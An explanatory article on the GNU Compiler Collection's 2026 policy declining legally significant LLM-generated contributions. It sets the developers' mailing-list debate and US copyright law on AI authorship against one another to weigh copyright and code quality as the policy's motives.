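# Copyright and code quality as explanations of GCC's 2026 ban on AI-generated code

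## What GCC's AI policy allows and forbids

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a set of free compilers, programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run. It began as the compiler for GNU, a project to create an operating system made entirely of free software. GCC now compiles languages including C, C++, Fortran, Ada, Go and COBOL, and Linux distributors build much of their software with it.

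On 29 July 2026 the GCC project announced that, for the time being, it would decline any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from the output of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code. GCC's *AI Policy* fits on one page and gives no reasons. *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code*, on the French site Developpez.com, pointed to the poor quality of AI code, while unclestephen (2026), in *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, attributed the ban to concern about where the code comes from. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly what the rule covers.

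### Who decides, and how a patch gets in

A steering committee makes GCC's major decisions. According to GCC, the committee dates from 1998 and exists to keep any one person, group or organization from taking control of the project. In April 1999 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit behind GNU, appointed it GCC's official maintainer. Members list their employers but do not represent them. They are meant to represent communities, such as Fortran users or kernel developers. The committee stays out of daily work. GCC says it acts only when someone raises an issue and that voting normally lasts two weeks.

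Contributors email patches, which are sets of proposed changes to the code, to a public mailing list. GCC asks for a description of the problem, test cases, a log entry and a statement of what the contributor tested. For a change to the core of the compiler, testing includes a "bootstrap", in which GCC compiles itself, and then a run of the test suites to check that nothing else broke. A maintainer (a developer with authority over all or part of the code) reviews the patch and approves it or sends it back. Contributors who hear nothing for about two weeks may send a reminder.

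A large patch also needs legal paperwork, however good the code is. One option is to assign the copyright to the FSF. GCC used to require this, but Edelsohn (2021), in *Update to GCC copyright assignment policy*, announced for the steering committee that the project would accept contributions without it. The Software Freedom Law Center's *gcc statement* on that decision says the FSF will remain the main copyright holder for a long time. The other option is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short declaration that originated with the Linux kernel and is reproduced in full in GCC's *Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) Sign-off*. The signer certifies one of three things: that they created the contribution at least in part and have the right to submit it under the project's license; that it builds on earlier work whose license, to the best of their knowledge, allows this; or that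 they received it from someone who made the same certification and have not changed it. To record the declaration, the signer adds a "Signed-off-by:" line to the patch, with a name by which the community knows them and can contact them if problems arise later. Small changes need neither an assignment nor a DCO.

The paperwork matters because of GCC's license. GCC's mission statement puts the compilers under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license (GCC, 2021). A copyleft license lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, provided that anyone who distributes a modified version passes on the same freedoms, including access to the source code. This condition is enforceable through ordinary copyright, because someone who ignores it has no permission to distribute the code and the copyright holder can sue. The GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* explains that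 the FSF can act against violations involving code assigned to it; for other code, legal action is up to the authors.

LLM output could upset this arrangement in two ways. It may have no human author, in which case nobody holds a copyright to license (the ownership problem). It may also copy someone else's protected code, which the contributor has no right to submit (the infringement problem).

### From a bug report to a policy

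In December 2025 someone attached to a GCC bug report a 123-line patch written by GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model. GCC had no AI policy at the time.

By April 2026, contributors wanted to know whether they could use AI for all or part of their work. On a page for a new working group, GCC (2026) noted that the GNU toolchain (GCC and its companion tools) had started to receive LLM-assisted contributions, and that projects such as the Linux kernel and the emulator QEMU already had preliminary policies. The steering committee approved the group on 24 April, with the GCC developer Jonathan Wakely as lead, and gave it at most three months for a first assessment. The group's main job was to recommend an initial policy, but it also planned to write up its reasoning because it considered the justification "as important as the policy itself". The page's section for the first assessment contains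 only a "TODO".

In June, while the group was still drafting the policy, Carlos O'Donell, one of its volunteers, offered to put up a stopgap policy banning all LLM contributions. Siddhesh Poyarekar, another toolchain developer, supported him. Myers (2026), replying in *Nominations for Anthropic’s Claude for Open Source program*, asked about non-native speakers who use an LLM to translate their comments into English. The final policy allows this.

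David Edelsohn, who had also sent the 2021 notice about copyright assignment, posted the announcement on 29 July. The working group had eight members by then, according to unclestephen's list. The thread drew thirteen replies from seven people by the end of July, according to GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026). Three of the seven were in the working group.

The committee expects to revise the policy as the community's views develop or when the wider GNU Project updates its position, and it will review the text by the start of 2027. This version was on GCC's website on 22 August 2026. News outlets do not seem to have reported any later amendment.

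### The clauses

The policy opens by stating that contributors deserve respect, that everyone should presume good faith, and that people who have not yet followed the rules should get guidance on how to do so. It specifies no penalties.

Under its central rule, GCC declines "any legally significant contributions which include LLM-generated content or are derived from" such content. "Significant" describes the whole contribution, not the part that came from the LLM. Read literally, the rule excludes a 200-line patch that a developer wrote by hand except for one six-line function from a chatbot, although a maintainer could accept those six lines as a patch of their own. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* also interprets the ban as applying if any part of a significant contribution traces back to an LLM.

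The phrase "derived from" extends the rule to code that a person has edited. Borisov, in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, takes this to mean that a contributor cannot clean up a substantial LLM implementation by hand and submit it as original work. Unclestephen likewise concludes that light editing or partial reworking is not enough if the result is still based on the model's output. Neither GCC nor these two writers give a test for when edited code is no longer based on that output.

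Two of the three kinds of material exempt from the ban are legally insignificant changes and test cases. Maintainers are "free to accept" either, so they may also refuse. LLM-generated changes that are legally insignificant must be clearly marked by the contributor and meet the usual requirements. Test cases can be any length, even if an LLM generated them entirely. A test case is typically a small program that reproduces a compiler bug or checks some behavior, and GCC runs its test cases to catch regressions. The policy gives no reason for treating tests differently. In a June message that Myers quotes, Poyarekar had remarked that developers already took tests from bug reports without much regard for who owned them. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) instead attributes the exception to bad tests being easier to remove than bad code.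 The 2021 mission statement already treated the test suites somewhat differently, placing them under various free licenses and the compilers under the GPL.

The third exemption covers code that GCC imports from other projects, for convenience or because something else needs it. The policy's example is libsanitizer, a library for detecting memory errors and similar faults in running programs. It comes from LLVM, a rival compiler project that lets contributors use AI tools if they disclose them and take responsibility for the result. The policy therefore allows LLM-generated code to enter GCC's source tree through LLVM.

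Contributions with LLM-generated content, including small changes and test cases, must have an "Assisted-by:" tag in the commit message, the note kept with each change in the project's permanent history. Imported code does not need the tag because the policy does not apply to it. It's FOSS notes that the Linux kernel adopted a similar tag earlier in 2026.

A human who understands the changes and can answer questions about them must submit the patch, and only a human may decide to include it. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by:" line that certifies the DCO. An LLM may not commit code to the repository, so an autonomous coding agent cannot have write access, even for trivial fixes.

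The rest of the policy covers uses of AI other than submitting its output. GCC allows screen readers, text-to-speech, direct translation, and help with spelling or grammar, provided the contributor verifies the result. Contributors may also use AI for research, analysis, debugging, and finding and reporting bugs, though they should not paste in a model's bug report verbatim "without due consideration". Reviewers may use an LLM to support their review of a patch but not to replace it. Research, analysis, debugging, bug discovery and patch review are allowed only if the output stays out of the contribution, so the main rule applies if a developer copies a model's suggested lines from a debugging session into a patch.

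### The threshold of about 15 lines

The figure of 15 lines comes from the GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes*, part of a manual for people who maintain GNU software. GCC's own policy contains no number. The manual is meant to help maintainers decide when to collect copyright papers. They need papers for more than "around 15 lines" of code or text, but not for a change of just a few lines. Because the limit is approximate, maintainers have to use some judgment near it.

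The GNU Project does not treat repetitive edits as legally significant, however long the patch is. If an LLM renamed one function in 300 files, a maintainer could still accept the patch as a small change. Ideas and bug reports do not count for copyright purposes either, because copyright does not cover ideas.

But small changes by one person add up, no matter how far apart they come. The GNU Project tells maintainers to search the change log for a contributor's earlier patches before installing a new one, and to ask for copyright papers covering all of them if together they are significant.

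That adding-up rule fits awkwardly with the AI policy. It was meant to cover newcomers who send several tiny fixes without ever signing anything. If it were applied literally to LLM output, a developer with ten thousand hand-written lines in GCC would already be far over the limit, and the exception for small AI changes would be open only to people who had contributed very little. This is almost certainly not the intention. Presumably maintainers would add up only the LLM-generated lines from each person, but the policy doesn't specify this. Lines are also counted per person rather than per LLM, so two people who each send a ten-line fix from the same LLM count under the manual as two contributors with ten lines each.

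### Five patches

For example, a maintainer may accept an eight-line fix written by an LLM for a crash in the Fortran front end, because it is below the threshold. A person must submit the fix with the "Assisted-by:" tag, understand it and have tested it like any other patch. The contributor doesn't need to sign anything, since GCC accepts small changes without an assignment or a DCO. A second eight-line fix from the same person would bring their total to 16 lines, which gives the maintainer reason to start tracking that total.

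The 123-line GPT-5-Codex fix of December 2025 would not be accepted today. It is about eight times the threshold, and disclosing the use of AI would not make it acceptable, because the tag is a condition for accepting small changes and test cases and does not exempt other code from the ban. Splitting the patch into nine pieces of 14 lines or fewer would not make it acceptable either, because one person's small changes are counted together. A maintainer could separately accept any test cases in the patch. The ban does not affect the bug report to which someone attached the patch, and a GCC developer could write a new fix for the same bug.

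GCC can accept a 200-line test case from an LLM if it carries the tag and a maintainer wants it. A test that long is well over the size GCC takes without an assignment or a DCO, so a contributor with no assignment on file would have to certify the DCO. That means certifying that they created the work "in whole or in part", that it is based on earlier work under a suitable license, or that it came from another person who had certified it. A test generated entirely by an LLM doesn't fit any of these options comfortably, unless writing the prompt counts as creating part of the test. GCC allows such tests but doesn't explain which option the contributor should use. Someone who trims the program, or adds the comments that specify the expected results, has a stronger claim to have created part of the test.

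If an LLM finds a bug and a developer writes the fix, the policy allows the fix at any length. It expressly permits bug discovery, and the patch doesn't need an "Assisted-by:" tag because it contains no LLM-generated content. The same applies if the LLM also explained the cause, for instance that the compiler frees a data structure too early. Such an explanation is an idea, and the developer wrote the code that GCC receives.

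The policy is hardest to apply when an LLM writes a 60-line fix and a contributor then reworks it by hand. If the contributor renames the variables, tidies the layout and simplifies a loop, the patch is still "derived from" LLM output and GCC declines it. If the contributor learns an approach from the LLM's version, puts it aside and writes a different implementation, the policy probably allows the patch. The GNU Project has long treated human suggestions that way. When someone sends an implementation and the maintainer writes a different one from the same idea, the maintainer needs no copyright papers from the sender. GCC has not said that it will extend this to LLMs, although its permission to use them for research and analysis suggests that it would. A contributor who replaces the LLM's lines one at a time until only ten of the sixty are left falls between these two cases. GCC would accept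 those ten lines as a separate patch, but they are still LLM-generated content, so on a literal reading of the policy GCC declines the whole 60-line contribution.

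## What GCC's developers said the rule was for

GCC's working group had planned a written justification, in the form of a detailed assessment with external references, but it does not seem to have appeared. The group's page, whose latest status entry is dated 27 April 2026, has only placeholders for the assessment and the recommendation. The assessment isn't on the policy page either, and no subject line in GCC's mailing-list archive for July mentions it.

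The group may have postponed it. Another of its goals was to decide whether GCC should release a simple policy at once and leave a more detailed one to a second working group. The policy looks a lot like the simple version. It is one page long, its central rule holds "for the time being", and the committee will review it within about five months.

The July announcement may hint at a legal reason for the rule. In *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, unclestephen reported that the steering committee would revise the policy as the tools develop and as the legal status of generated code becomes clearer. If the remark about legal status is the committee's own wording, it is the closest thing to an official reason. But the policy page ties revision to the community's views and the GNU Project's position, and does not mention legal status. Unclestephen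 also presented his account of the developers' motives as a reading of the policy's wording, so the remark about legal status could be his own interpretation too.

That leaves what individual developers wrote while GCC was working on the policy, and the wording they ended up with.

### The draft of April 2026 and its author

The discussion began on 14 March, when a contributor who posts as Jerry D and works with GCC's Fortran developers asked whether GCC had a policy on LLMs. He had noticed that LLMs were getting very good at fixing bugs, though they sometimes changed unrelated lines. Jeffrey Law replied the same day that the steering committee was trying to work out a good policy.

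A month later, on 16 April, Richard Earnshaw noted on the GCC mailing list (2026) that the Linux kernel had adopted a policy and asked about GCC's progress. Someone replied that "Carlos and I" had prepared a draft, that the steering committee was also looking into it, and that the FSF was working on its own policies. Under the draft, contributors could use AI for assistance, ideas and testing, but GCC would not accept AI-generated code. The message gave three reasons: the legal status of such code is unclear, nobody can copyright it, and it does not meet the legal prerequisites for GCC contributions. Those prerequisites are presumably the choice between assigning copyright to the FSF and certifying the DCO. The first two reasons are slightly inconsistent, since code that definitely has no copyright has a fairly clear legal status. All three reasons are legal, and the message does not mention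 bugs, bad code or reviewers' time.

The author was almost certainly Jonathan Wakely. The name has to be inferred because Christopher Albert, a contributor who replied on 17 April, quoted the message without it, and later posts copied his quotation. Wakely answered Albert within hours and defended the draft, adding to its reasons as if they were his own. About a week later, the committee put Wakely in charge of the working group. A minor clue is that the line introducing Earnshaw's words has the same date format as Wakely's other emails, while Richard Biener's emails use a different one.

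Albert wrote that he trusted "Richard and Carlos" to find a balanced solution, which suggests that someone named Richard wrote the draft instead. Earnshaw can't have written it, because the message containing the draft answers his question. Biener is unlikely, because the next day he asked for "Assisted-by:" tags, which the draft already included. Albert probably took the name from the top of the message he was answering, where Earnshaw's name appeared.

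### Wakely on copying

Albert had written GCC patches using AI tools under his direction. He objected that the law was less absolute than the draft assumed, and that this approach had produced good fixes, which he had reviewed and tested himself.

Wakely did not take up the second point, and he never suggested that the patches were poor or had taken too much of reviewers' time. On the GCC mailing list, he asked how Albert could attest that an LLM had not reproduced code almost word for word from another project. He explained that he was worried that the output might be an unlicensed copy of code someone already owned, as well as that nobody could copyright it. Wakely was therefore considering both ownership and infringement by 17 April, but the summary of the draft doesn't mention infringement.

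Albert replied that the DCO exists so that the signer takes responsibility, and cited a GitHub study that had found verbatim copying to be very rare. Wakely answered on the GCC mailing list that contributors know whether they typed or pasted code, but have no way to tell whether an LLM copied its output from the training data, so anyone who certifies that it didn't is making a claim they can't support. He dismissed the study as GitHub vouching for a product it sells, and pointed to a paper on LLMs reproducing copyrighted books.

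Another participant on the GCC mailing list pointed out that the researchers in that paper had told the model to continue a literary work verbatim, which developers don't do when they ask for a bug fix. The objection weakens Wakely's evidence that copying is likely. It matters less to his main argument, which holds even if copying is rare, because the contributor would still be vouching for something they can't check. Albert said that he considered the risk very low and would accept it himself. Wakely replied that the project did not have to accept it too, and Albert did not pursue the point.

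GCC's existing certification process makes the problem slightly worse. Edelsohn's 2021 notice lets developers with commit access add their names to a list to certify all their future commits under the DCO. A developer on that list who later starts using an LLM has already certified any of its output they commit.

### Biener on convincing mistakes

Quality did come up in April, most clearly from Richard Biener, one of the developers who send out GCC's release status reports. He agreed "to some extent" on the GCC mailing list with Albert, who thought the human contributor's responsibility should be the deciding factor. But Biener wanted at least the disclosure tags that the kernel had introduced, and he found it very difficult to trust people without a track record to follow the spirit of a "grey" policy.

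He also worried about parts of GCC that few people understand. LLMs hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements or faulty code that looks right, and Biener thought they did so convincingly enough that the quality of GCC's code might decline. If several active developers know a part of the compiler well, one of them is likely to notice when a patch is based on a misunderstanding of the code. Where nobody knows the code well, the reviewer has to rely much more on the contributor's explanation, and a fluent but wrong explanation is hard to catch.

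Biener immediately qualified this, writing that the problem was unmaintained code and any contribution to it, not LLMs as such. A rule designed around his worry would look quite different from GCC's. It might require more review for neglected parts of the compiler, whoever wrote the patch, or let established developers do things that newcomers could not.

Biener seems to have been thinking along such lines a week later. According to Digestware's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), a machine-written summary of the list and so a weak source, he suggested on 25 April that LLMs might help to finish neglected transitions in GCC but were not ready to implement new compiler features. Eric Botcazou reportedly agreed and suggested restricting LLM changes to a local scope. If the summary is right, both were sorting contributions by the kind of work involved, which the final policy doesn't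 do. A long, non-repetitive conversion of old code, perhaps the sort of job Biener had in mind, is over the policy's legal threshold, while a tiny new feature could be under it.

Opponents of a strict rule worried about quality too. In his reply to Biener on the GCC mailing list, Albert wrote that other projects refuse AI contributions because they fear a flood of unqualified code, and that one of his own projects had received automatically generated contributions that were completely useless. He proposed disclosure and perhaps some automatic screening. Jerry D (2026) asked the others not to act against their own interests. He thought that an LLM working without human interaction would produce garbage, but that repeated human correction, followed by testing from several reviewers, had worked for the Fortran compiler.

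So the developers who talked about quality in April mostly wanted conditions on AI code, and the draft that excluded it gave legal reasons. This is evidence about how the policy started, but any member of the working group could later have supported the ban because of the quality of AI code.

### Pinski and the wider objections

Andrea Pinski wanted Albert's patches rejected outright, for several reasons. Albert had admitted not publicly disclosing his use of AI because he feared reviewers would turn the patches down. Pinski replied on the GCC mailing list that reviewers should have turned them down, and should now reject them because of the concealment. Pinski was shocked that anyone would try this at GCC when OpenJDK, the open-source Java project, rejects such work, and cited OpenJDK's concerns about safety, security and intellectual property.

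Pinski objected that LLMs are closed off to many people, harm the environment, and turn unknown input into code that may not be legal. Only the last objection can explain why GCC bans LLM-generated code but still permits research, debugging and review with LLMs. Those uses also consume electricity and often rely on the same proprietary services. A long debugging session could easily use more computing power than generating a 20-line fix. If the committee had wanted to keep developers away from closed or polluting tools, allowing these uses would have made little sense. Pinski and others who share the first two objections could still have welcomed the ban as a partial victory.

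The arguments seem to have broadened in late April. GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), another machine-written digest, lists concerns about maintainability, ecology and geopolitics, and a dispute over definitions. One participant, Giacomo Tesio, asked why auto-completion by an LLM should count when completion by a simpler plugin does not. Copyright is one reason to treat them differently, because a plugin that only completes names from the file a developer is editing is unlikely to insert another project's code, whereas an LLM has learned from a vast amount of other projects' code. Quality gives no obvious reason to, since a wrong suggestion is wrong whichever program made it.

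### The GNU Project's position

GCC was not deciding entirely on its own. GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026) reports that the working group discussed a recent email from Richard Stallman, the founder of GNU, about AI policies for GNU projects. At the time, the group hoped to give the steering committee its recommendations by the end of June. The digest does not describe Stallman's views, and the email does not seem to be public, so the digest can't settle what the rule was for. It does show that the group discussed GNU-wide policy, which fits GCC's plan to revise its own policy when the GNU Project's position changes.

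Emacs, GNU's text editor, was waiting for the same decision from the GNU Project, which would apply to all GNU packages. In the meantime, it did not accept LLM-generated code "as a precaution", according to a message from its mailing list that mistermodal quoted on the forum site Lemmy in *What is the policy/attitude towards LLM contributions in GNU Emacs?*. The post links to an FSF licensing article about a settlement involving the AI company Anthropic, which hints at a legal precaution, although mistermodal may have added the link.

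A common rule for every GNU package makes more sense for licensing than for quality. The packages mostly share a license and a legal steward, while a text editor and a compiler have different reviewers and tolerances for bugs. This argument is weak, because the GNU Project could also object to LLMs on principle, for instance because so many are proprietary.

### Testing the wording

The length threshold is the clearest sign that the rule is about copyright. GCC declines a 300-line patch from an LLM however good it is, but a maintainer may accept a poor 10-line one. Short patches are not especially safe in a compiler, where one wrong line can make correct programs misbehave. lechynte.srht.site also interprets the limit as being about copyright, and adds that maintainers may still refuse a 14-line patch if they dislike it. A Linuxiac report quoted by Slashdot describes the excluded material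 as "copyright-significant".

The quality explanation could treat length as a rough measure of review burden, but it doesn't explain the adding-up rule. Longer patches usually take longer to check, and GNU's lenient treatment of repetitive edits fits too, because a reviewer can get through 300 identical renames quickly. But under the adding-up rule, as It's FOSS notes, enough small edits from one person become significant. Two eight-line fixes take the same time to review whether they come from one person or two. Adding them up makes sense if the question is how much copyrightable work GCC has taken from a single source.

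The phrase "derived from" is even harder to explain by quality. A quality rule should stop applying once a competent person has fixed the code's problems, but GCC's rule still applies. If an LLM has copied a function from a proprietary program, the owner's copyright claim also survives renaming the variables and tidying the loops. The phrase fits the ownership problem less well. A person who substantially rewrites generated code may have a copyright in the changes, as Albert had argued in April, but GCC declines the rewritten version too.

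(Jerry D had used the same words for the opposite purpose. He argued that if a developer gives an LLM pieces of GCC's own code to work from, everything it produces is "derived from" GCC.)

The change from the April draft to the final policy also suggests that the working group was concerned about copyright. The draft banned all AI-generated code, while the final version allows small changes, up to the size at which GNU maintainers start to ask for copyright papers. GNU had set that threshold years earlier for copyright purposes. If the working group had relaxed the draft because it was less worried about bad code, it could have made exceptions for trusted developers or well-tested parts of the compiler instead.

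Other clauses concern quality, notably the requirement that a human understand the patch and the rule that LLM review may not replace human review. Neither has much to do with who owns the code, since a contributor can understand every line of a function without knowing whether the LLM copied it. The requirement to understand the patch at least partly addresses Biener's worry, because someone who has to explain a change is more likely to notice that it rests on a hallucination.

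Yet these safeguards count against the quality explanation for the ban itself. GCC evidently considers them, together with ordinary review, good enough for small AI-written changes to the compiler. If bad code were the only concern, GCC could have applied them to larger changes too and let maintainers reject whatever failed. It needs another reason to decline a 300-line patch that a contributor understands and reviewers like. Copyright is one such reason, and review burden might be another, but the adding-up rule and the "derived from" clause would be odd ways to reduce that burden.

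The exemption for imported code fits neither explanation well. Libsanitizer is part of GCC's source tree, so a copied function in it would be a legal problem for GCC as a distributor, and a bug in it would affect GCC's users. The exemption is most likely practical, because GCC cannot set the rules of the projects it borrows from and would otherwise have to trace the origin of their code or stop importing it.

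The policy's legal wording doesn't prove that the developers' motives were purely legal. GNU's definition was ready to use, and the policy opens by acknowledging that people hold strong and very different opinions about LLMs. Developers who disagreed about why AI code was a problem could still have agreed on what to ban, and leaving out the reasons would have made agreement easier. This is a guess, but it would explain how Wakely's legal reasoning could shape the text even if some of those who approved it cared more about quality.

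### Why tests are different

The test-case exception at first seems to be evidence against the copyright explanation. The policy allows "legally significant" tests from an LLM, so GCC's developers recognize that copyright matters for these tests and accept them anyway. A test that copies someone else's program infringes copyright as much as a compiler function that does so, and GCC distributes its tests with its source code.

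The only developer's comment that bears directly on the exception is nevertheless about copyright. In a June remark quoted by Myers, Siddhesh Poyarekar said the test-suite exception that others had asked for was "probably not that big a deal", because GCC was relaxed about who owns the tests in bug reports. In other words, GCC already tolerated more legal risk in its tests than in its compiler, and LLM-generated tests would not change much. Poyarekar was not in the working group, though, and he was explaining why the exception would do little harm, not why anyone wanted it.

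Concern about code quality can also explain the exception for tests. The blog lechynte.srht.site gives the reason that a bad test is easier to remove than bad code, which is sensible engineering, though it doesn't attribute this reason to any GCC developer. Tests are also easier to check, because a developer can run a new test on the compiler before and after a fix and see whether it fails the first time and passes the second. An LLM can write a test that expects the wrong behavior, so this check doesn't catch everything, but it catches more than reading the code would.

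Ease of removal helps with copyright just as much. If someone claims copyright in a test, GCC's developers can delete the file and the compiler will work as before, but a claim to part of the optimizer may force them to rewrite that part and everything built on it. Ownership also matters less for tests, because a company that wants to take GCC's code without honoring the GPL presumably wants the compiler, not the programs that check it. The exception is therefore about as consistent with a quality policy as with a copyright policy that weighs how much damage a problem could do. Poyarekar's remark slightly favors the copyright explanation.

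## The case that the ban is about copyright

Three writers who covered the policy in its first days linked it to copyright, but their claims differed in strength. In *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, unclestephen, the most careful of the three, inferred from the policy's wording that GCC's developers worried first about where code comes from and whether GCC can lawfully distribute it, and "not only" about its quality. That leaves room for quality as a second motive. The concerns about origin and lawful distribution are closer to the infringement problem than to the ownership problem, since anyone may lawfully distribute code that nobody owns.

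Borisov described the rule throughout as one about "copyright-significant" material, but he offered no reason why GCC might have adopted it. He also misstated the rule once, writing that GCC will turn down LLM material "protected by copyright". GNU's term refers to contributions large and original enough for copyright to matter if a person had written them. If purely generated code has no copyright, a ban on copyrighted material would let in most LLM material.

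The blogger at lechynte.srht.site went furthest, calling copyright "the real driver" of the policy. The post supports this with a legal argument about the ownership problem rather than with anything GCC's developers said. It argues that the GPL depends on copyright and that code without a human author has a doubtful copyright, so accepting such code undermines the "entire enforcement chain". Most of the argument holds up, though "entire" is too strong.

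### From the GPL to the human author

The GPL binds people only because they would otherwise need the owner's permission to copy the code. If a piece of code has no owner, nobody needs permission, so the GPL's conditions have no force.

Under US law, copyright also requires a human author, who owns it from the moment the work exists. If an LLM writes a function and no person has enough control over its expression, the function has no author and therefore no copyright. A contributor might sign GCC's paperwork in good faith, but the assignment would transfer no copyright to the FSF. A rival could then copy the function into a closed-source compiler, and neither the FSF nor the contributor would have grounds to sue.

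This reasoning also explains why GCC can be less strict about small changes. GCC gets no useful copyright from a six-line fix written by a human, so it loses nothing by accepting the same fix from an LLM.

Guix, GNU's package manager, considered a different rule from GCC's. According to a commenter cited by lechynte.srht.site, a draft policy would have refused LLM output creative enough for copyright and accepted mechanical output, such as format conversions and package metadata. The proposal did not pass. In practice the two rules might often give the same result, because GNU's guidance already exempts repetitive edits. But Guix's maintainers would have had to judge the originality of each patch, whereas GCC's can usually start by counting lines.

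### What US law has settled

US courts have held that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) reasoned that the Copyright Act assumes an author who can own property, sign documents, die and leave heirs, and that it treats machines as tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as the government's lawyers had urged (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026).

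*Thaler* is a narrow decision, and the Supreme Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the image autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but Millett did not consider this argument because Thaler had waived it by not raising it with the Office. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) points out that the ruling leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Developers who send LLM-assisted patches to GCC nearly always have some involvement, since they have described the bug, rejected bad attempts, and perhaps rewritten part of the result.

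The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance on such cases. It guides registration but does not bind the courts. The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make the user an author. It tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture left out some requested details, such as highly detailed wood, and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The Office took such differences as evidence that the system, not the user, determines how the idea is expressed.

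A developer might tell an LLM to free a data structure after a loop instead of inside it. That instruction is only an idea, and the LLM determines the structure and wording of the fix. The Office cites a 1989 case about commissioned software in which the court held that supplying the idea for a program gives someone no better claim to authorship than supplying the disk.

The Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, and says that neither this nor picking the best of several outputs is authorship. Copyright rewards original expression, not effort, so a contributor could spend a week prompting and testing and still own no copyright in the resulting code. One Hacker News commenter was exasperated that programmers insist on people reviewing and refining what an LLM writes, yet copyright lawyers give them no credit for it.

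People can still acquire copyright in work they make with AI in roughly three ways. The first is to give the system their own work. The Office registered an image that an AI system had made from an artist's drawing, but the registration covered only the parts of the drawing still visible in the result. By the same logic, if a developer pastes in a hand-written function and asks an LLM to extend it, the surviving hand-written lines stay under copyright and the new ones may have none. This partly supports Jerry D's argument in April that output made from GCC's own code derives from GCC. The second way is to edit the output creatively, and the third is to select and arrange several pieces of it creatively. In the last two cases, the copyright covers only what the person added.

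A court in Colorado may soon rule on whether a person who directs an AI is the author of its output. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Copyright Office asked him to exclude the generated elements from his claim, and refused registration when he would not. Unlike Thaler, Allen says he is the author. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and the court does not seem to have ruled before GCC announced its policy two months later. If Allen wins, contributors who direct an LLM closely will have a better claim to own the code it generates, at least until an appeal.

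### A few unowned parts in a large program

Suppose GCC had accepted a 300-line optimization written entirely by an LLM, and a company then shipped a closed-source version of GCC. The company would still violate the GPL, because it would have copied millions of lines that people wrote. The U.S. Copyright Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), states that AI material does not prevent a larger human-made work from having copyright. The Office gives the example of a film with AI-generated special effects, where the film has copyright even if the effects on their own do not.

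The company could still take just the 300 lines and put them in its own compiler. That would be legal if nobody owned them, but it might not be very useful. Code inside a compiler relies heavily on the data structures around it, so the company would have to adapt the optimization or copy the surrounding GCC code, which does have owners. The Slashdot commenter allo similarly argued that ownerless code in GCC is hardly useful without the GPL code around it. Another commenter, Junta, thought that LLM code without copyright would be no worse for GCC than public domain code, which free software projects can already include.

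The loss would be greater if the LLM had written something large and self-contained, such as a complete runtime library. A competitor could then take a useful product without giving anything back. Over many years, LLM code could also replace so much human code that little of the compiler remained under enforceable copyleft, though GCC is nowhere near that point. Another Slashdot commenter, gweihir, seems to have had this in mind when warning that the GPL could fail if "too much" of the code came from LLMs.

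A much more alarming version of the argument appeared in late July on the ghc-devs mailing list, where developers of the Haskell compiler GHC were debating their own LLM policy. A participant named Damian wrote that, according to some legal scholars, a significant amount of AI-generated material could make a whole work lose its copyright. He didn't name the scholars, and the case law he cited, the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Thaler*, doesn't support the claim. Thaler himself said the image in that case had no human contribution, so the court never had to decide what happens to a mixed work. The Copyright Office has reached the opposite conclusion from the one Damian described. Damian acknowledged that art is not code and that the law is unsettled.

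Parts of GCC that no one owns could still make its copyright harder to enforce. American authors generally have to register a copyright before they can sue over it in the US. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to describe what the human author contributed. If GCC had accepted years of mixed human and LLM code, the FSF might struggle to describe it accurately. A company accused of copying one file could also argue that an LLM wrote the lines it copied. GCC's "Assisted-by:" tag would help, but it only shows that an LLM contributed to a commit, not which lines it wrote.

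Junta doubted that companies would argue that LLM content weakens the GPL, because many now use LLMs to write proprietary code and would have more to lose. This is plausible for large software firms, but a small hardware maker that ships a modified compiler and has little proprietary code would have less reason to avoid that argument.

### Albert's three legal systems

Christopher Albert made the best-informed objection to the copyright argument during the April discussion on the GCC mailing list. He set out the law in the US, the EU and the UK and concluded that none of the three supports excluding all code with substantial AI involvement. He thought the more relevant question was whether a person had enough authorship and control over the final result.

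His summary of US law is accurate but incomplete. He relied on the Copyright Office report and said that AI assistance does not defeat copyright, that purely generated material has none, and that human selection, arrangement and modification may have some. But he left out the report's conclusions about prompts, which matter a great deal for patches like his. In the Office's view, directing the tools and approving the result do not make him the author. He would have a copyright in whatever he wrote or creatively rewrote himself, but he doesn't say in his message how much that was.

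Albert identified authorship and control as the legal question, but then proposed that GCC's decisive criterion should be whether the contributor takes full responsibility for the patch. A project can sensibly demand responsibility, but that doesn't establish copyright, because a developer can take full responsibility for code that nobody owns.

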